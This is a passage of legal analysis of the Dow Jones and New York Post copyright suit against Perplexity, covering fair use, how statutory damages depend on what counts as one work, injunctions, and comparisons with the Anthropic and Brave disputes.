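Perplexity's remaining argument is that such answers are too rare to matter. The Second Circuit said in the Google case that some lost sales are tolerable, and that the effect on the market must be "meaningful or significant". OpenAI is making the same argument, and its expert found 24 verbatim reproductions of the plaintiffs' articles in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs. At that rate, Perplexity would have produced about 300 a month from the 250 million questions it received monthly in 2024. The true figure is probably higher, because Perplexity gives the model the article each time.

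The rarity of reproductions is a stronger argument for Perplexity when a court considers the market as a whole than when it considers any one answer. A court asks what would happen if the conduct became widespread, and Perplexity would probably not want to defend a general right to reproduce newspaper columns on request. Sag's brief argues that judges should measure transformativeness by outputs under realistic conditions. That approach would help Perplexity if nearly all the reproductions came from the publishers' own testers, but it would help the publishers if ordinary subscribers were using Pro to get around paywalls.

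Fair use is a closer question when the copy is partial. The 139 words copied from the August *Post* article are more than a typical Google snippet but far less than a ten-minute clip. They were also the article's opening, and in *Meltwater* Judge Cote gave weight to the particular care newspapers take in writing openings. The invented paragraphs that followed don't make the copying more transformative in any way that helps Perplexity.

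Perplexity needs a fair use defence only for summaries that follow an article closely enough to infringe, and *Comline* is a serious obstacle to that defence. The Second Circuit also rejected Comline's fair use defence, finding that its abstracts were not transformative and competed with the newspaper publisher's own products. Perplexity would have to argue that answers combining several sources differ from those abstracts. That argument is plausible for some answers, but not for a summary of one *Journal* story.

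### When the two claims could come out differently

Failla could rule that the index is fair use but the verbatim answers are not. The *TVEyes* case ended in much the same way, with the database allowed and the clips forbidden. Perplexity could then keep its copies but would have to stop the product from repeating them, probably by limiting how many words it takes from each source.

She could also reach the opposite result for summaries. If nearly every logged answer based on the *Journal* restates facts in new words, the output claim would fail for those answers, but Perplexity would still have copied the articles to write them. *Ross* supports holding it liable for that internal copying, and the Roosevelt example supports excusing it. This is the hardest version of the case because Perplexity's readers would be getting only facts that anyone may legally repeat, yet the *Journal* might still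 be losing their visits.

The Supreme Court said in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) that fair use is ultimately a legal question for judges, although a jury may have to settle disputed facts first. Several such facts could change the result here. Perplexity's extraction argument is stronger if its index holds short passages for days than if it holds complete articles for years. Evidence that the system fetched paywalled text through a disguised crawler would weaken its fair use claim, though it would not decide the claim alone.

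Perplexity's dealings with publishers are less likely to be decisive than they seem. Knobbe Martens' *CNN's Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against Perplexity AI* suggests that a company that negotiated for a licence and then used the content without one may struggle to persuade a jury that it acted lawfully. That could well be true of CNN's suit, but the Supreme Court held in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994) that if a use is otherwise fair, the user doesn't need permission, and asking for it doesn't count against them.

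## What the publishers could win or settle for

In their complaint, Dow Jones and NYP Holdings ask for up to $150,000 for each infringement, "including each unauthorized digital copy", as well as their own losses and Perplexity's profits. They also want an injunction, a court order that would stop Perplexity from copying their articles or answering questions from any index that contains them, even another company's. Perplexity would also have to destroy the copies it already has and any index that it could not show to be free of their work. For the trademark count, they ask for an order against false attributions and up to three times their losses.

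The publishers cannot collect every kind of copyright damages they list. Before final judgment, a copyright owner must choose between statutory damages, which fall within a range set by law, and actual damages, which are the owner's losses plus any further profit the infringer made from the copying. Whichever side wins can also ask for its legal fees.

### Statutory damages

The Copyright Act allows between $750 and $30,000 for each work infringed, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. If Perplexity infringed all 336 works in the case, the publishers would get between $252,000 and $10.08 million, or up to $50.4 million if the infringement was wilful. Either side can have a jury choose the amount, as the Supreme Court held in *Feltner v. Columbia Pictures* (1998).

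Infringement is wilful if the company knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the possibility. The July 2024 letter helps the publishers show this, and the founders' emails might too. But a company that reasonably believed its copying was fair use has a good defence against wilfulness, and the law on retrieval is unsettled enough to make that belief plausible.

The demand for $150,000 per copy conflicts with the statute, which provides one award "for all infringements involved in the action, with respect to any one work". If Perplexity copied the Mets column into its index, passed it to a model 500 times and showed it to 20 users, the publishers would still get one award for it. The jury could consider the number of copies when choosing an amount within the range. A separate award for each copy would produce absurd totals, since an answer engine might process a single popular article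 thousands of times a day. In *Arista Records v. Lime Group* (2011), record companies wanted a separate award for every user who had shared a song. Judge Kimba Wood refused, partly because the total could have run into the trillions of dollars.

The statute lets copyright owners claim statutory damages and legal fees if they register a work within three months of publication, even if the copying came before registration. An answer engine may copy a story within minutes, faster than any newspaper can register it. Regular registrations would therefore preserve the publishers' right to claim these remedies even for same-day copying.

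### What counts as one work

The $50.4 million ceiling assumes 336 works, a count that may be wrong. Failla used "works" and "registrations" interchangeably in her August 2025 opinion, where the difference did not affect her ruling. The Copyright Office lets a newspaper register a whole month of issues together, so one registration can cover thousands of articles.

Under the statute, all the parts of a compilation count as one work. In *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010), two songwriters wanted a separate award for each song on two albums that the defendants had sold without permission. The Second Circuit allowed only one award per album because the songwriters had issued the songs as albums, even though the defendants had sold some songs individually and each song might have had its own copyright. The songwriters received $2,400 in total.

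Perplexity can argue that an issue of the *Journal* is like an album. The publishers can answer with *MP3tunes*, in which the Second Circuit allowed separate awards for songs that the record companies had also released individually. The *Journal* and the *Post* put each article on its own web page, where readers can open it separately. Perplexity could reply that the *Journal* sells subscriptions to the whole newspaper, not single articles. That reply seems weaker for the *Post*, whose readers often reach a single story through a link.

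Registering a month of issues together probably doesn't make them one work, because the Copyright Office's rules treat each issue as a separate work. The table shows how much the choice of what counts as one work matters. It assumes 26 issues in each registration, about a month of a newspaper published six days a week, and uses 200,000 articles as the lowest number that fits the publishers' claim of "hundreds of thousands".

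| What counts as one work | Number | At $750 | At $30,000 | At $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each registration | 336 | $252,000 | $10.08 million | $50.4 million |
| Each issue | 8,736 | $6.55 million | $262 million | $1.31 billion |
| Each article | 200,000 | $150 million | $6 billion | $30 billion |

The lower rows are only illustrations. An issue counts only if Perplexity copied something from it, and the publishers would need the index snapshots and logs to prove that. A judge would also be very unlikely to let a $30 billion award stand. But the minimum for 200,000 articles is about three times the maximum for 336 registrations, so the counting rule could matter more than whether Perplexity acted wilfully.

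Several other appeals courts, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ask whether each part of a compilation has independent economic value. Under that test the publishers would have a better chance of counting each article separately. Perplexity's failure to move the case to San Francisco may have left it with the more favourable rule on damages.

### Actual losses and Perplexity's profits

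Actual damages do not depend on how many works a newspaper contains. The publishers could claim any lost subscriptions and advertising they could prove, but an unpaid licence fee is easier to calculate. In *On Davis v. The Gap* (2001), the Second Circuit held that an owner may recover the fair market value of a licence the infringer should have bought. Meta will pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. If a jury thought the two newspapers' articles were worth a tenth of that to Perplexity, or $5 million a year, four years of use would come to $20 million, about twice the ordinary statutory maximum for 336 works.

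Perplexity's profits are probably smaller than its reported revenue suggests, which would limit what the publishers could win from them. According to 东方财富网's *Perplexity首席执行官表示 年化收入刚刚突破10亿美元* (2026), a brief on a Chinese financial news site, Srinivas said in November 2026 that annualised revenue had just passed $1 billion. Annualised revenue is usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so Perplexity may not have taken in that much in any year.

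The publishers cannot simply present the billion dollars to a jury. In *Davis*, a designer's eyewear appeared in a Gap advertisement without his permission, and the court held that he had to start from revenue reasonably related to the infringement, not the company's total sales. Perplexity could then subtract its costs and whatever it earned for reasons other than the infringement. 虎嗅网's *Perplexity AI估值超300亿美元，英伟达拟参与新一轮融资* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth to Perplexity Computer, an agent launched in February 2026 that carries out complex tasks on a computer. Annualised revenue rose from below $250 million at the start of the year to above $750 million by August. Little of that increase would count as profit from copying the *Post*. If the answer engine loses money, there may be no profit for the publishers to recover.

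The trademark count adds less than its demand for triple damages suggests, because the publishers must still prove that the false attributions caused them a loss. They could ask for Perplexity's profits instead, but would have to connect those to the false attributions too.

### The sums beside Perplexity's finances

The maximum award for wilful infringement of 336 works, $50.4 million, equals about 18 days of Perplexity's revenue at $1 billion a year. It is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the $20 billion at which, according to 虎嗅网, investors valued Perplexity in its previous funding round. The minimum award, $252,000, equals a little over two hours of revenue and would probably not cover the publishers' legal fees.

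The American Bazaar's *Nvidia in talks to invest in Perplexity at over $30 billion valuation* (2026) reported in August that the chipmaker was discussing an investment at a higher valuation. *Perplexity Valuation 2026* (Pritchard, 2026) found in October that most published figures still came from one 2025 funding round, so $20 billion is the safer number. But a valuation isn't cash, and Perplexity could still struggle to pay an award counted by issue, which could exceed its annual revenue.

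Srinivas has said that Perplexity could list on the stock market as early as 2027 (Dobler, 2026, *Srinivas*). A company that sells shares to the public has to disclose its important lawsuits, and investors may dislike a claim whose size nobody can estimate to within a factor of a hundred. That gives Perplexity a reason to settle before listing, though a weaker one than if this were the only suit, because CNN, Britannica, the *New York Times* and others would still be suing.

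### An injunction and removal from the index

An injunction could be worth more to the publishers than the damages. If Perplexity could not use the *Journal* without permission, it would have to do without the newspaper or agree on a price.

The publishers would not automatically get an injunction if they proved infringement. Under *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a plaintiff must show that it has suffered irreparable injury, that money would not be an adequate remedy, that the balance of hardships favours an order, and that an order would not harm the public interest. *eBay* was a patent case, but the Second Circuit applied its approach to copyright in *Salinger v. Colting* (2010) and told judges not to presume irreparable injury. Congress restored that presumption for trademark cases in 2020, so an order against false attributions may be easier to get.

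News Corp's licences make this test harder for the publishers to meet. They use the licences to show that their articles have a market price, but money can usually repair a loss that has a market price. The publishers can answer that nobody can reliably count the readers who never visited their sites, and that damages for past articles don't protect future ones. An order limited to the articles in the lawsuit would be nearly useless to a daily newspaper, but courts sometimes extend an injunction to future works when the infringer is likely to continue.

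The demand to destroy whole indexes goes much further. An index may hold pages from millions of unrelated websites, and the publishers want to make Perplexity prove that none of the text is theirs. The Copyright Act lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies or some other "reasonable disposition" of them. A judge seems far more likely to order Perplexity to delete the publishers' articles and let it keep the rest.

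To remove one publisher, Perplexity would first have to stop its crawlers and on-demand tools from opening the publisher's sites. It would then have to delete the stored pages, any passages cut from them, and the strings of numbers its software uses to find passages by meaning, which the publishers call "vectorized" copies. It would be harder to find the same articles on licensees' sites, on pages that copied them, and in results bought from other search companies. Perplexity could compare new text with the publishers' articles and block close matches, but it would need some record of the articles. It would also have to keep the archive of old answers for now, because the other plaintiffs need it as evidence.

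Blocking the publisher's own sites can be quick. News Corp's *Defendants’ Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) states that Brave, a browser and search company, began leaving News Corp's sites out of its search results around March 2025. News Corp was not satisfied, because it believed Brave was still copying its articles from elsewhere on the web. An order against Perplexity would probably lead to the same argument. It also would not stop Perplexity from reporting the *Journal*'s facts if it found them in another newspaper's story.

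### Anthropic's settlement over pirated books

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle *Bartz* by destroying the pirated files and paying $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 482,000 books. At that rate, the 336 works in the Perplexity case would come to about $1 million, and 200,000 articles would come to $600 million. The rate is of little use until somebody decides what to count. Books are easier to count, since each one was normally published and registered separately.

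Anthropic was also in a much worse position than Perplexity is now. Judge Alsup had already refused to treat its pirated library as fair use, had let the authors sue as a class, and had set a trial for December 2025. With that many books, statutory damages would have been at least about $360 million, and could have been more than $72 billion if the infringement was found wilful. No judge has ruled against Perplexity on the merits, and the publishers do not accuse it of downloading pirate libraries. Anthropic's payment settled past conduct, but an answer engine needs new articles every day. A settlement with Perplexity would therefore probably have to include a licence or an agreement to stop using the publishers' articles.

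Bloomberg Law's *‘Chicken Soup’ Publisher Adds to Copyright Suits of AI Giants* (2026) reported that the publisher of the *Chicken Soup for the Soul* books had opted out of Anthropic's settlement and sued Anthropic and several other companies, including Perplexity, over training on pirated copies.

### News Corp and Brave

The Brave dispute looks like a closer precedent because it involved the same two publishers, who asked for nearly the same remedies. Brave sells search results to AI companies through an API. News Corp alleged that these results contained long verbatim excerpts, such as about 215 words from one *Post* article, and named Perplexity as one of Brave's customers.

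Brave sued first, in March 2025, seeking a declaration that its practices were lawful. News Corp had sent it a cease-and-desist letter 13 days earlier. The two sides dropped that case in June to negotiate, and Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Brave Software, News Corp. voluntarily dismiss case* (2025) quotes an agreement that left them free to sue again. News Corp thought it had a deal after nearly a year of talks, but Brave walked away and filed a new suit in May 2026. News Corp countersued in July, seeking an injunction and up to $150,000 per infringement (Stempel, 2026).

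On 2 December 2026 News Corp and Brave agreed to dismiss all their claims with prejudice, so neither can bring them again. *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* (Katz, 2026) reports that they did not disclose the terms. Brave may have paid, bought a licence or promised to keep News Corp's articles out of its index. News Corp may also have decided that the case was not worth pursuing. Brave gave up its own claim that News Corp had misused its copyrights, so the dismissal does not show who conceded more.

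Even with the terms, the comparison with Brave would be limited. News Corp put Brave's annualised revenue at about $100 million, a tenth of Perplexity's latest figure, and Brave had removed News Corp's sites from its results early in the dispute. The second case between News Corp and Brave ended after less than seven months, whereas Dow Jones, NYP Holdings and Perplexity have already paid for most of an expensive discovery. Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* that four other newspapers had also sued Brave a month before the dismissal.

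The agreement could still affect this case if it covers text that Brave had already sold. Perplexity might then argue that some of the *Journal* and *Post* material it received through Brave was licensed, or that the publishers had already been paid for it. No public source shows whether the agreement includes terms about Brave's customers.
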